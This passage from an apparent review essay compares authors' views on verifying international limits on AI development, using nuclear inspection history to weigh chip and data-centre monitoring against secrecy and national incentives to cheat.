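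Baker also advises governments to start with a limited system and expand it. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But early systems can have serious gaps. One IAEA system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The countries with undeclared plants either gave up their programmes or were caught before they had a bomb, so the failures did less harm than they might have. Inspectors of AI chips might not have years to correct such a mistake.

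In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less confident that better technology will settle the matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

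Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with the added difficulty that data showing whether a company is training a banned model may also reveal how the model works and how much computing the company's government could mobilise in a war. Better analysis of this data makes it easier both to detect cheating and to spy. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, its rivals will become more suspicious, and politicians who oppose the agreement will demand more access. Baker treats secrecy mainly as an engineering problem, whereas Daley thinks technically better monitoring can make agreement less likely.

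UNSCOM's experience supports Daley, since American eavesdropping helped discredit inspections that were otherwise working. He recommends putting technical limits on what inspectors can learn, letting the inspected side check those limits itself, and jointly testing the equipment before negotiations begin. The scientists who designed the monitoring for the later nuclear test ban took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

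His argument applies less to a closed data centre than to a working one, because inspectors learn few secrets from a hall of switched-off servers and even fewer from an empty hall. But they also have to look for undeclared chips, which requires access to working data centres, army bases and company records.

Daley and Scher also disagree about who would want such an agreement. Scher argues that superintelligence would destroy its maker along with everyone else, so no sensible government would gain by cheating. Daley notes that a government that expects a lasting advantage from being first has no reason to accept monitoring. Both can be right, because they describe governments with different beliefs about AI. A government that shares Scher's view could tolerate considerable doubt about its rival's small clusters, since the rival would have little reason to misuse them, but one that expects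 a lasting advantage would find even 16 unmonitored chips hard to accept.
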